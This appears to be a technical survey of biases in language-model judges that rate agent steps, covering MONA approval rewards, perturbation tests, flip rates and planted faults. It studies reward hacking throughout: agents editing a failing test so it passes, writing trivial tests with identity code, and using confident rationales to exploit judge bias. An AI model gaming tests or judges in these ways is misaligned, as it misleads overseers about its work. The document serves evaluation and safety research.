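# Systematic biases of language-model judges when rating agent actions

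## How a judge's rating becomes an agent's reward

A language-model judge is a language model that rates or compares the output of another model. Developers turned to these judges because human ratings are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4's verdicts on chat answers matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

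Judges now also rate agents, which are language models that work on a task through a series of actions, such as tool calls, clicks or code edits. The judges' ratings can serve as a benchmark score or as a reward, a number that a training procedure uses to make some actions more likely and others less. When the ratings serve as a reward, a bias in the judge changes what the agent learns to do. Bias here means a systematic shift in ratings caused by a feature that has no bearing on the action's true value.

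### One failing test, three possible actions

In an invented example, an agent is repairing the code of an online shop. One test fails because the function that totals a basket returns 90 where the test expects 95. The agent could read the file with the discount rules, change a line of the discount code on a guess, or change the number in the test from 95 to 90. The last option would make the test pass, but the customer would still pay the wrong price.

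The action the agent picks, together with the text it writes alongside it, is one step. The trajectory is the full record of what the agent saw, wrote and did at each step. A judge can read the finished trajectory and decide whether the agent succeeded. A step judge instead rates one action at a time by how much it helps the rest of the task. It might give 7 out of 10 for reading the file, 4 for the guess and 1 for editing the test.

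Most published measurements of judge bias concern finished answers or whole trajectories. Applying them to judges that rate individual steps requires an inference that is safer for some biases than for others.

### Two ways to credit an action

In reinforcement learning an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and training adjusts its policy, which is its tendency to choose one action over another. The trouble is that useful actions often earn nothing when they happen. Reading the discount file fixes no test. Ordinary reinforcement learning handles this by crediting each action with the rewards that come after it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, state an objective equivalent to

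$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_i + \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{\,T-i}\, r_T \,\right]$$

$\pi$ is the policy, and $r_i$ is the reward for the action it chooses at step $i$, given the task and everything in the run so far. The terms after $r_i$ are the rewards for later steps, up to the last step, $T$. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the ways the run could continue, which depend on the policy and the environment's responses. The max means that the goal of training is to find the policy with the largest average total. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the test passes two steps after the agent reads the file, giving a reward of 1, reading the file gets a credit of 0.81.

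MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, and it cuts the link between an action and later rewards. Its objective is shorter:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \left( r^I_i + r^A_i \right)$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward for the action at step $i$, and $r^A_i$ is the approval reward, the overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be, made without observing its consequences. Rewards from later steps are not added. The overseer can be a person or a model. If it is a step judge, $r^A_i$ is the judge's rating. In the shop example, reading the file might get an immediate reward of 0 and an approval reward of 0.7. The agent keeps the 0.7 whether or not the test passes. Without the approval reward, a myopic agent would have no reason to read the file.

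MONA changes the training procedure only slightly. Farquhar and colleagues collect trajectories as usual, split each into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward unless the environment already includes it, and run the ordinary update on those episodes. The restriction on what the overseer may observe matters more, because approval that depends on results can bring back the behaviour MONA is meant to prevent.

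The MONA paper also proves that if the approval for each action equalled the expected future reward under the best possible policy, an agent that looked only one step ahead would follow a best possible policy. So when a perfectly optimized MONA agent falls short of the best policy, the cause is the approval, which consists of the judge's ratings when a step judge is used.

### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

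Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward without being what the designer wanted. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. If the reward is the number of passing tests, changing 95 to 90 in the test is an example. In multi-step reward hacking, the high return requires at least two steps together. An agent might write a weak test early in a run and, some steps later, wrong code that passes it.

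They argue that the multi-step kind is harder to catch because there are far more sequences of actions than single actions, and because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones.

MONA targets multi-step hacking, and its effect can be stated as a theorem about the agent's incentives. The theorem uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows run from each quantity to the quantities it affects. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that quantity, to something the training rewards. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run from the current action through every later state to every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to influence all of them. Under MONA, the paths stop at the current step, so the agent has an incentive to influence only the situation its action directly creates, the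 immediate reward, and the current approval.

Farquhar and colleagues note that a MONA agent can still gain by making the rater think that an action will turn out well. The agent can therefore still exploit judge bias, along with any flaw in the immediate reward. If the judge adds a point whenever a confident summary accompanies an action, the agent can earn that point at every step and keep it even if a failure follows. An outcome reward, computed from what happened after the agent acted, would at least counteract the error in runs that visibly fail, but MONA deliberately gives up that correction.

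The theorem concerns incentives and doesn't predict behaviour, and Farquhar and colleagues don't guarantee that a MONA agent will avoid multi-step hacks. The agent can start one by accident if the first move happens to score well, and it can also bring tendencies from earlier training that the current rewards never encouraged. They think the accidental route is unlikely in practice, but a judge biased towards the first move would make it more likely.

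### The test-writing experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on an agent built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first step of each run, the agent read a short Python problem and wrote ten test cases. In the second, it wrote the code while able to see those tests. A frozen copy of the same Gemini model judged the tests. It gave a test 1 point if the input was valid and the expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these held and 0 if neither did, then averaged the points. It did not assess whether the tests covered the problem. The reward for the code was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

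Ten training runs used ordinary reinforcement learning and ten used MONA. Both kinds received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code also counted toward the earlier step of writing the tests.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward climbed while performance on separate, high-quality tests stayed low. By about 500 training steps, the agent was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent solved the same problem by calling Python's sorting function. It received less measured reward than the ordinary agent but wrote better code.

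This is direct evidence about ratings of single steps, because the judge scored the tests without seeing the code that followed. But the setting was artificial. Gemini already solved such problems well, so the prompt told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. Farquhar and colleagues believe this affected exploration in subtle ways.

The experiment also provides limited evidence about judge bias. The judge ignored test coverage, so ten copies of one correct test would have earned the same full marks as ten varied correct tests, and the MONA agent gained nothing by repeating a test. If the judge had preferred short or repetitive tests, MONA would have trained the agent to write them. MONA also does not prevent the single-step hack that this environment still allows, in which the code recognises the test inputs and returns the expected output for each.

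*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for another of the original environments, a small gridworld where the agent can block a camera and then collect a reward twice. In the released results, ordinary reinforcement learning ended with a hacking rate of 91.5%, while MONA with perfect approval ended at 0.0% and showed the intended behaviour in 99.9% of cases. When Heath replaced perfect approval with approval that a classifier had learned from data, hacking stayed at zero, but the best run showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of cases. Heath attributes this to too little optimization. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original, so they don't show how an imperfect judge would perform under full training.

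### True value, bias and noise

To reason about an imperfect judge it helps to take a rating apart. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, whose experiments concern whole answers and written scoring criteria, model the score as

$$J(x, y, \mathcal{R}) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + B(y; \mathcal{B}) + \epsilon$$

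$J$ is the judge's score, $x$ the task, $y$ the model's response and $\mathcal{R}$ the list of criteria. $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's true value. $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's set of biases, $\mathcal{B}$, on that response. $\epsilon$ is noise, the part of the score that changes when the same judge rates the same response again. The formula extends fairly easily to a step judge if $x$ is the task and the trajectory so far, and $y$ is the proposed action with its accompanying text.

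In these terms, Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as training during which the average of $B$ rises while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls. The training procedure uses only the total, so it reinforces a one-point gain from bias as much as a one-point gain from better work.

A natural response to an unreliable judge is to ask it several times and take the mean. For $n$ ratings of the same action, the mean is

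$$\bar{J} = r_{\text{true}} + B + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \epsilon_k$$

If the noise terms are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the last term has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. $B$ is the same in every rating, so averaging doesn't change it.

Averaging several ratings can even make the judge more likely to rank the wrong action first. In an example with invented numbers, reading the discount file has a true value of 6 and no bias, while the guessed edit has a true value of 5 and a bias of +1.5 because its description sounds thorough. Each rating also has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. With one rating per action, the noise leads the judge to rank the better action first about 36% of the time. With 25 ratings per action, that falls to about 4%, because averaging reduces the noise but not the bias.

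Over many training updates, random noise in the judge's ratings tends to cancel out, while bias keeps pushing the policy in the same direction.

Real judges can combine low noise with large bias. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) had judges compare pairs of answers, then repeat the comparison either unchanged or with one feature altered. On factual questions, Claude 3.5 gave the same verdict 99.9% of the time when nothing changed, but only 66.0% of the time when one of the answers was given an emotional tone. Averaging over repeats would have corrected almost none of the changed verdicts. The judges were rating finished answers, but averaging doesn't remove bias from ratings of agent actions either.

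### Biases known from chat answers

The catalogue of judge biases grew out of tests on chat models. Zheng and colleagues examined position, verbosity and self-preference in 2023. Ye and colleagues extended the list to twelve in 2024, adding among others the pull of a claimed majority opinion and of irrelevant details. Five recur in work on agents:

- Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt; when Zheng and colleagues swapped two similar answers, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%.
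- Verbosity bias is a preference for longer text; padding that added no information won over GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 for 91.3% of 23 answers, and GPT-4 for 8.7%.
- Authority bias is credit for a citation regardless of its worth; Ye and colleagues inserted invented sources and found that fake books and quotations swayed judges more than fake web links.
- Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output; Zheng and colleagues saw hints of it in GPT-4 and Claude-v1 but not in GPT-3.5, and called their data too thin to decide.
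- Familiarity bias, which *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) connects with self-preference, is a tilt toward wording that the judge model finds predictable.

Panickssery and colleagues provided firmer evidence on self-preference in 2024. According to *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), they found that models can recognise their own text, and that models better at recognising it prefer it more strongly. This matters for training whenever the agent and judge share a base model, as they did in the test-writing experiment.

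The list describes older judges, and an auditor should not assume it describes a current one. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reran nine of the tests from Ye and colleagues on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. Beyond the verdicts that change when the same comparison is repeated, swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 for the newer judges, compared with 37 and 21 for the older two. GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding, but the newer judges penalized it. Emotional tone and invented citations still affected verdicts as much as before. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that verbosity bias also differs between model families, so a correction that suits one provider's judge may not suit another's.

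Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight models that return a probability for each answer instead of written text. Under four of the cues, the typical model kept its verdict but shifted its probability by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of prompts. A count of reversed verdicts would leave out these shifts, but they would change the reward in a training procedure that uses the probability as its reward.

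### What is different about rating an agent's steps

The figures in that catalogue all concern finished answers. *BabelJudge* (2026) says the same biases apply when judges compare agent trajectories, and adds others that don't arise with chat answers: a preference for the longer trajectory whether or not the extra steps help, and a failure to notice that the agent called an undefined tool or passed a tool the wrong values. The preference for longer trajectories has no direct counterpart in a judge that rates one action, but such a judge could plausibly miss the same tool errors, since a wrong value occurs within a single step.

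Timing is a larger difference. A chat answer is complete when the judge reads it, and the judge sometimes has a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 wrong solutions to maths problems, and it accepted 14 of 20 under the default prompt but only 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution. An agent's step, such as "open the discount file next", has no reference solution. Its result arrives several steps later, if at all, so the step judge has to predict the result and can't check that prediction when it gives the rating.

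A step judge also has far more to read than the judge in the chat tests, which saw a question and two answers. The step judge may see dozens of earlier steps, with file contents, error messages and the agent's own remarks, and a cue that shifts the rating can appear anywhere in them.

An agent usually adds a rationale, its written reasons for taking an action. An agent that changes 95 to 90 in the test, for example, might write that it is correcting an outdated expectation. This explanation doesn't change the code, but it may well affect the rating, including through its tone, length and appeals to authority. A reader can fairly count clarity or tone as part of a chat answer's quality because the words are the product, whereas in agent work the product is the action.

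*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* argues that an evaluator should grade signals recorded in outside systems, not the agent's account of what it did. A step judge under MONA can only partly follow that advice. It can check the agent's claims against the recorded state of the code before the action, but it can't use the recorded results of the action, because an approval reward has to exclude them.

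## Testing a judge by changing one feature at a time

An auditor can isolate a judge's bias by having the judge rate the same action twice, with one irrelevant feature changed between the ratings. This is a perturbation test. If primes mark the edited version, the difference between the two ratings is

$$J' - J = (r'_{\text{true}} - r_{\text{true}}) + (B' - B) + (\epsilon' - \epsilon)$$

If the edit doesn't change the action's value, the first bracket is zero. Averaging over repeated ratings shrinks the last bracket. The rest is the bias that the feature causes.

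### The procedure

Suppose the agent in the shop example changes the expected total in the test from 95 to 90, and the auditor wants to know whether a confident tone raises the rating of such steps.

1. Collect steps or trajectories with labels the auditor trusts. Here they are steps that weaken a test to make it pass.
2. Choose one feature, in this case how confidently the agent writes.
3. Change that feature and nothing else. "The expected total may be out of date" becomes "The expected total is out of date". The task, the earlier steps, the tool outputs and the edit to the test stay the same.
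4. Have the judge rate both versions several times, with the same prompt and settings.
5. Compare each step with its own edited version, then compare that shift with the shift between two ratings of the unedited step.

All the ratings should come from one session. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, ran a 14-billion-parameter judge in August and again in October, after the software that serves the model had been updated. Both runs used the same prompt and set the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's output, to zero. Only 289 of 400 verdicts were the same in both runs. An auditor who rated the originals in August and the edited versions in October would have mistaken the effect of the software update for a bias.

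A judge can also pass this test by ignoring its input. Mohammadi's smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of 400 agent runs as faulty, including all 100 that contained no fault, so almost no change of tone could have changed its verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness*, a testing tool that covers agent tasks as well as written answers, therefore pairs edits that preserve meaning, which should not change the score, with edits that change meaning, which should. In preliminary experiments, none of four judges was reliable across all the settings.

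### Where trusted labels come from

Without labels, the auditor can measure a shift in ratings but can't tell whether the shift made a correct verdict wrong.

The easiest way to check an agent's actions is with a program that runs the tests or compares a database with its expected state. But many useful steps, such as reading the discount file, change nothing that a program can check. A program also detects only the errors that someone wrote a rule for. Mohammadi's rule checker caught every fault of four types and none of two others. An extra rule about the order of tool calls would have caught all 50 faults of one of the missed types, but it also flagged 27 of 47 real agent runs that the original checker had passed.

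Repeated continuations come closer to what a step judge should predict. The auditor restores the state just after a step, lets an agent finish the task many times, and takes the share of successes as the value of that step. This takes many runs. If one action leads to success 60% of the time and another 50%, 20 continuations of each give a difference with a standard error of about 16 points, which is larger than the 10-point gap. With 200 of each, the standard error is still about 5 points. The estimate also depends on the agent that finishes the task, because a weak agent may fail even after a good step. And if the step was a bad edit to the test used as the success check, it gets a high value.

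Human annotators can rate a step that no program can check, but they too have to predict its consequences, and they disagree. In *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), people reviewed a program's scores for 120 plans of tool calls. They agreed with 92.7% of the scores overall but only 82.5% of those for the arguments passed to tools, mostly because the program penalised extra arguments that the tool would have accepted. Only one person reviewed each plan, so the study didn't measure how often two reviewers would agree. Seeing the program's scores may also have made the reviewers more likely to agree with them.

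Some auditors have a stronger model label the trajectories instead of people. *Gaming the Judge* (2026), which tests judges by rewriting agents' stated reasons, used GPT-5 to label 500 trajectories after checking a small subset by hand. Such labels are least reliable where the labelling model shares the judge's biases.

Another way to get labels, without rating anything, is to damage a run that is known to be good. The damaged version is worse by construction, provided that the damage matters.

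### Flips, and how many would have happened anyway

The flip rate is the share of verdicts that reverse after the edit. For an auditor worried about rewarding bad work, the most useful version counts only failed attempts that the judge first rejected, which is how *Gaming the Judge* defines it:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{failed attempts rejected at first and passed after the edit}}{\text{failed attempts rejected at first}}$$

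The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that the judge marks as successful. Its change can be absolute, $\text{FPR}' - \text{FPR}$, or relative, $(\text{FPR}' - \text{FPR})/\text{FPR}$.

Flip rates need a baseline, as an example with invented numbers shows. A judge reads 250 failed attempts, correctly rejects 200 and wrongly passes 50. After the auditor makes the agent's tone more confident, the judge passes 30 of the 200, a flip rate of 15%. But when the auditor reruns the judge on the unedited attempts, 12 of the 200 also flip, or 6%. The net effect of the tone is therefore 9 percentage points.

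Some of the 200 were borderline cases that the judge happened to reject the first time, so a few will pass on any second reading. The false positive rate is less affected by this, because the judge will also reject some of the 50 wrongly passed attempts on a re-run. If, after the edit, the judge passes 30 of the 200 and rejects 5 of the 50, the rate rises from 50 in 250 (20%) to 75 in 250 (30%), an absolute increase of 10 percentage points and a relative increase of 50%.

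The re-run baseline can be large. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. Yagubyan also calls this the flip rate, although the answers did not change. Answer order varied randomly between trials, so position bias accounts for some of the disagreement. Yagubyan and *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) both found that setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but does not remove it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1.

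These figures all come from judging written answers. In Yagubyan's tests, a majority vote needed 11 repeats on average to match the 50-trial majority with 95% probability, but the pairs of answers were deliberately close in quality. Anyone auditing a judge of agent steps should measure how much its results vary between re-runs on the actual steps, and choose the number of repeats from that.

### Could the difference be chance?

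Because each edited attempt has an unedited twin, the right significance test compares twins. For pass-or-fail verdicts this is McNemar's test, which looks only at the attempts where the two verdicts differ. Suppose that 5 of the 200 attempts passed both on the re-run and after the edit. Then 25 passed only after the edit and 7 only on the re-run. If tone had no effect, each of those 32 attempts would be equally likely to fall on either side, and the chance of a split at least this uneven is

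$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{32}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{32} \approx 0.002$$

So the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is much less certain, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 14 points.

An auditor who tests a dozen features can get some small $p$-values by chance. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) used McNemar's test for 18 comparisons between judge models and applied Holm's correction to address this problem. With 12 features, the correction requires the smallest $p$-value to be below 0.05/12, the next below 0.05/11, and so on until one fails. The auditor should also resample whole trajectories when computing the interval, because 20 steps from one trajectory are not 20 independent cases.

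A count of flips could miss a rise from 2 to 4 when a step judge gives ratings from 0 to 10. The auditor instead calculates the difference $d$ between the ratings in each pair, averages the differences to get $\bar d$, and uses the paired $t$-test, $t = \bar d/(s_d/\sqrt{n})$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of pairs.

Even a significant shift may not be caused by the feature being tested. If the edit adds a sentence saying that the agent has checked its work, it also makes the text longer, and the judge may be reacting to length. A length-matched placebo can separate the two effects. This is a second edit that adds an equally long sentence with nothing relevant in it. In the invented example, suppose the placebo flips 22 of the 200 attempts. Then 5 of the 9 net points come from adding any sentence (22 flips against 12), and 4 come from the claim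 of having checked (30 against 22).

### Planting faults in agent runs

*BabelJudge* defines nine edits that damage a good agent run. Five affect a single tool call: changing an argument's value, removing a required argument, adding a meaningless one, naming the wrong tool, and inserting a call to a tool that does not exist. The other four delete an intermediate step, corrupt a tool's result, cut the run off halfway, or pad it with repeated steps. The judge compares the damaged run with the original in both orders.

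Four measures describe how the judge responds to the edits. Tool accuracy is how often the judge prefers the original run. Argument accuracy is the same rate, counted only for edits that change or remove arguments. Hallucination detection is how often the judge prefers the run without the invented tool. Trajectory-length bias is how often it prefers the padded run.

The agent part of BabelJudge is only a proposal, with hand-written demonstration tasks and no reported results. The published measurements cover one 7-billion-parameter judge rating written answers in four languages, with ten reference answers per language. That judge preferred the undamaged answer in 83.5% of its decisions in Hindi and 66.0% in Swahili, but we can infer little about agents from these results. The five edits to single calls would still suit a step judge well, because an auditor could show the judge the history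 up to the edited call and ask it to rate only that call.

Mohammadi did measure judges on agent runs. The setting was a simulated customer-support desk with seven tools and a written procedure for refunds. A script produced correct runs. A program then changed one step in a run and replayed the calls, so that the simulation itself generated the tool outputs. The judges read 400 runs: 100 clean ones and 50 with each of six faults, such as refunding without checking eligibility. Every faulty run had a clean parent, and the main measure was the difference

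$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty runs flagged} - \text{share of their clean parents flagged}$$

One judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six faults left that reply unchanged, so the judge could not detect them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of those runs, depending on the fault, but it flagged the clean parent runs just as often, so $\Delta$ was zero. An auditor who tested only the faulty runs would have mistaken these flags for detections.

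When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of those runs and none of the 100 clean ones. With only 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. To separate the effect of seeing the steps from the effect of being told to check them, Mohammadi also showed the judge every step but asked only about the reply. $\Delta$ on those four faults was then 0.69, compared with 1.00 when the judge was told to check each step.

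Even when the judge checked each step, it usually missed an invented promise in the agent's reply. In 50 runs where the agent added such a promise to an otherwise correct reply, $\Delta$ was only 0.18. Of the four promises tested, the judge caught one all 8 times it appeared and the other three only once in 42 runs combined, so the average mostly reflects how often the program picked the promise that was easy to catch.

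These verdicts were on whole runs, and some of them depended on information that a step judge would lack. One fault was a policy lookup for an invented product code. The lookup fails, and the failure is in the record the judge read. A step judge that rates the call in advance would not see that failure. But the missing eligibility check is already apparent when the agent proposes the refund, so success on that fault plausibly carries over to step judging.

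### Scoring plans of tool calls against a program

AgentJudgeBench is a much larger test of how closely judges agree with a program when scoring plans of tool calls. Verma and colleagues generated 3,808 business tasks, each with a correct sequence of two to five calls, and wrote every request in an easy, a medium and a hard version. The hard version is vaguer but needs the same calls. Five models wrote plans. Six judges then scored each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four criteria: choice of tools, structure of the arguments, order of the calls, and coverage of the request. A program scored the same criteria on a scale from 0 to 1. The agreement between judge score $\ell$ and program score $p$ is $1 - |p - \ell|$, averaged over the four criteria and all the plans.

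Without a reference solution, the judges' average agreement fell from 90–92% on easy requests to 78–80% on hard ones. The six judges ranged from an open model with 20 billion parameters to GPT-5.4, but size made almost no difference on hard requests. Combining all six did no better than the best one alone, which suggests that they misjudge the same plans.

The 78–80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that gave every plan full marks would have reached about 75% on the hard plans, which was their average score. The prompt had told the judges to start from full marks. Changing the default to 0.5 raised agreement by 4 to 6 points on plans from the two weakest plan-writing models and by at most 1 point on plans from the other three. Verma and colleagues did not train an agent on these scores, but they point out that such a lenient judge would give nearly constant reward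 on hard tasks, where the agent most needs correcting.

One part of the study works like a perturbation test, because it keeps the plan fixed and changes the judge's prompt. Showing the judge the correct calls lowered agreement by 3.9 points for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 1.5 for GPT-5.4. The researchers then replaced the correct calls with those of a different task. On hard requests, Gemini's agreement was 78.9% with either reference and 84.6% with none, so the presence of a reference lowered agreement regardless of its content. The size of this effect is somewhat uncertain, because the main results give 82.2% for the correct reference in the same condition. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, scored about the same with the wrong reference as with none.

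In AgentJudgeBench, as in step rating, the judge reads the calls before anyone has run them. But it scores several calls together and is given no history of earlier steps, so the benchmark's percentages shouldn't be read as error rates for a step judge.

### Twelve cues in written answers

The broadest set of single-cue measurements comes from *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark built from pairs of chat answers with a human preference, starting with 500 pairs for each of twelve biases. For seven biases of style, a Gemini model rewrote both answers, adding the cue to the worse one and removing it from the better one. For the other five, the researchers swapped the order of the answers, inserted a remark about what most people prefer, placed a phrase of hesitation between the answers, or stated a gender or race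 before the better answer. A stronger Gemini model then checked the rewritten pairs and those with identity statements, and dropped any in which the better answer no longer seemed better. This left between 291 and 397 pairs for each of those biases.

The bias sensitivity rate is the share of initially correct preferences that become wrong after the edit. The table gives this rate in percent for the four cues most likely to appear in an agent's rationale, along with the average over all twelve.

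| Judge | Length | Cited authority | Assertive tone | Specific detail | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 10.0 | 11.8 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 12.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 28.2 | 35.3 | 45.5 | 35.2 |
| Prometheus 7B v2.0 | 51.2 | 62.5 | 68.4 | 68.6 | 42.4 |

Prometheus, a model trained specifically to judge, did worst of the 18 judges tested. Several reward models, which output a score with no written reasoning, had high accuracy on the unedited pairs but still often reversed their preferences after the edits, so high accuracy on unedited pairs doesn't show that a judge is robust. Zhou and colleagues also used edited pairs to train less biased judges.

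The study doesn't report how often the judges change their verdicts when the same comparison is re-run unchanged, so a rate of 3% or even 10% may be mostly noise, though 60% can't be. The ranking of cues could carry over to text accompanying an agent's action, since a confident sentence is much the same in both settings. The percentages probably won't carry over, because the judges were choosing between two finished answers and all of these models are now more than a year old.

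### When the edit changes more than the feature

Everything above depends on the true value of the step staying fixed, which is hard to guarantee because an agent's rationale often reveals what it will do next. If the agent writes that it is opening the discount file to look for a seasonal rate, a judge can reasonably expect a sensible next step. An edit that shortens the text by cutting the mention of the seasonal rate also removes that evidence, so a lower rating would be correct. Editing only tone or repetition, and keeping the plan intact, avoids this problem.

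Planted faults can also leave accidental traces. In 75 of Mohammadi's runs, the agent refunded the wrong amount, but the reply, copied from the clean run, still gave the right one. This mismatch gave the judge a second clue, one that a real agent would rarely leave. The rule checker found faults in 13 of 60 runs by a real agent, all of which had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. The sample is small and the same model acted as agent and judge, but the planted faults were probably easier to spot.

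An auditor can look for such leaks by having the judge score several qualities at once. *Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems* (2026) damaged one part of a trading agent's behaviour at a time. The score for that part fell by 1.6 to 2.4 points on average, and the other five scores moved by 0.2 to 0.5. Small side effects like these are expected when an early error harms later decisions. If a change of tone lowered the score for correct arguments, that would suggest either bias or a careless edit, and the auditor would have to read the pairs to tell which.

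The model that makes the edits is another source of error. Zhou and colleagues compared original answers with answers that Gemini had rewritten, so their figures include any effect of Gemini's general style, and judges are known to favour wording that is predictable to them. A fairer baseline would be the same answers rewritten by Gemini without the cue. They also filtered out the pairs that misled the stronger Gemini model, so a judge with similar weaknesses would look better on the remaining pairs.

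Finally, a verdict on a whole run is a poor substitute for ratings of individual steps. A failed run may contain 19 good steps and one bad one, so labelling every step by the outcome would count many correct ratings as errors. Editing the rationale for one step out of 20 may also raise that step's rating by 2 points without reversing the verdict on the run. If a judge will supply approval rewards, the auditor should therefore test it on single steps, show it only the information it will have during training, and record how much the rating changes.

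## Comparing candidate actions and the effect of their order

A step judge can rate one proposed action at a time, or it can read several candidate actions together and pick the best. Comparing is often easier. A judge may clearly prefer reading the discount file to guessing at a fix, yet have no firm basis for rating it 7 rather than 8. But when two actions are in the same prompt, one of them has to come first, and the judge may favour it for that reason alone.

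### Scoring, comparing and ranking

Systems for web agents, which click and type on websites, use all of these formats. A prompt in *Web-Shepherd* (2025) has the judge score one action on its own, from 1 to 5, by how much it helps toward the user's goal. *WebOperator* (2025) likewise gives each candidate a value between 0 and 1 before the agent executes any of them. In *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), the judge picks between two candidates for the next action and may return a tie only when neither is clearly better. In *WebDART* (2025), the judge sees all the candidates at once, with the agent's reasons for each, and ranks or filters them.

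These systems mostly use the verdict to choose what the agent does next. For training, the verdict has to become a number. A single score needs almost no conversion, since 7 out of 10 can serve as an approval reward of 0.7. Many training procedures then set the score against those of other attempts at the same task. One common procedure, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), computes

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

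where $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that single scores work badly for this procedure once an agent has become fairly good. The scores of its trajectories bunch together, say between 0.8 and 0.9, and the judge's scores for one trajectory vary about as much between readings as the scores of different trajectories do. Dividing by a small $\sigma$ then magnifies the noise. If four equally good attempts happen to score 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86, the last gets an advantage of 1.41, the same as if the scores were 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8.

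An alternative is to compare trajectories in pairs. The judge scores both trajectories in each pair twice, once in each order, and the one with the higher total wins. In the simplest version, a trajectory's final score is its win rate, the share of the other trajectories in its group that it beat. A trajectory that beat five of seven others would have a final score of 5/7, or about 0.71.

Comparing every pair among eight trajectories in both orders takes 56 calls to the judge. A knockout tournament, seeded by first comparing each trajectory with a common reference, needs half as many calls, and Zhang and colleagues found that it ranked trajectories almost as accurately. Agents trained on these tournament rankings did better on travel planning and research tasks than agents trained with GRPO on single scores. However, Zhang and colleagues treat the judge's preference for length as part of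 the noise that comparison is meant to overcome. A consistent preference for length is a bias rather than noise, and it can affect comparisons as easily as single scores.

Training on comparisons of single actions takes extra work because an ordinary run contains only one action at each step, so the designer has to sample alternatives from the same state. A win rate also doesn't measure absolute quality. If all four candidates tamper with the failing test, the least bad one still wins every comparison and earns the maximum reward. A judge scoring them separately could give all four a score of 1 out of 10, but normalising within the group, as GRPO does, would also discard that information.

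### What swapping the order removes

Suppose a judge compares actions A and B and returns a number for how strongly it prefers the one listed first. Let $q$ be the true value of A minus that of B. Let $f$ be the extra credit A gets for features the judge likes, such as length, and let $b$ be the bonus for being listed first. With A first, the preference is

$$m_{AB} = q + f + b$$

With B first, the differences in quality and features change sign, but the position bonus doesn't:

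$$m_{BA} = -q - f + b$$

This second number is a preference for B, so A's lead in that order is $-m_{BA} = q + f - b$. Averaging A's lead over the two orders gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(m_{AB} - m_{BA}\right) = q + f$$

The position term has gone, but the feature term remains in full.

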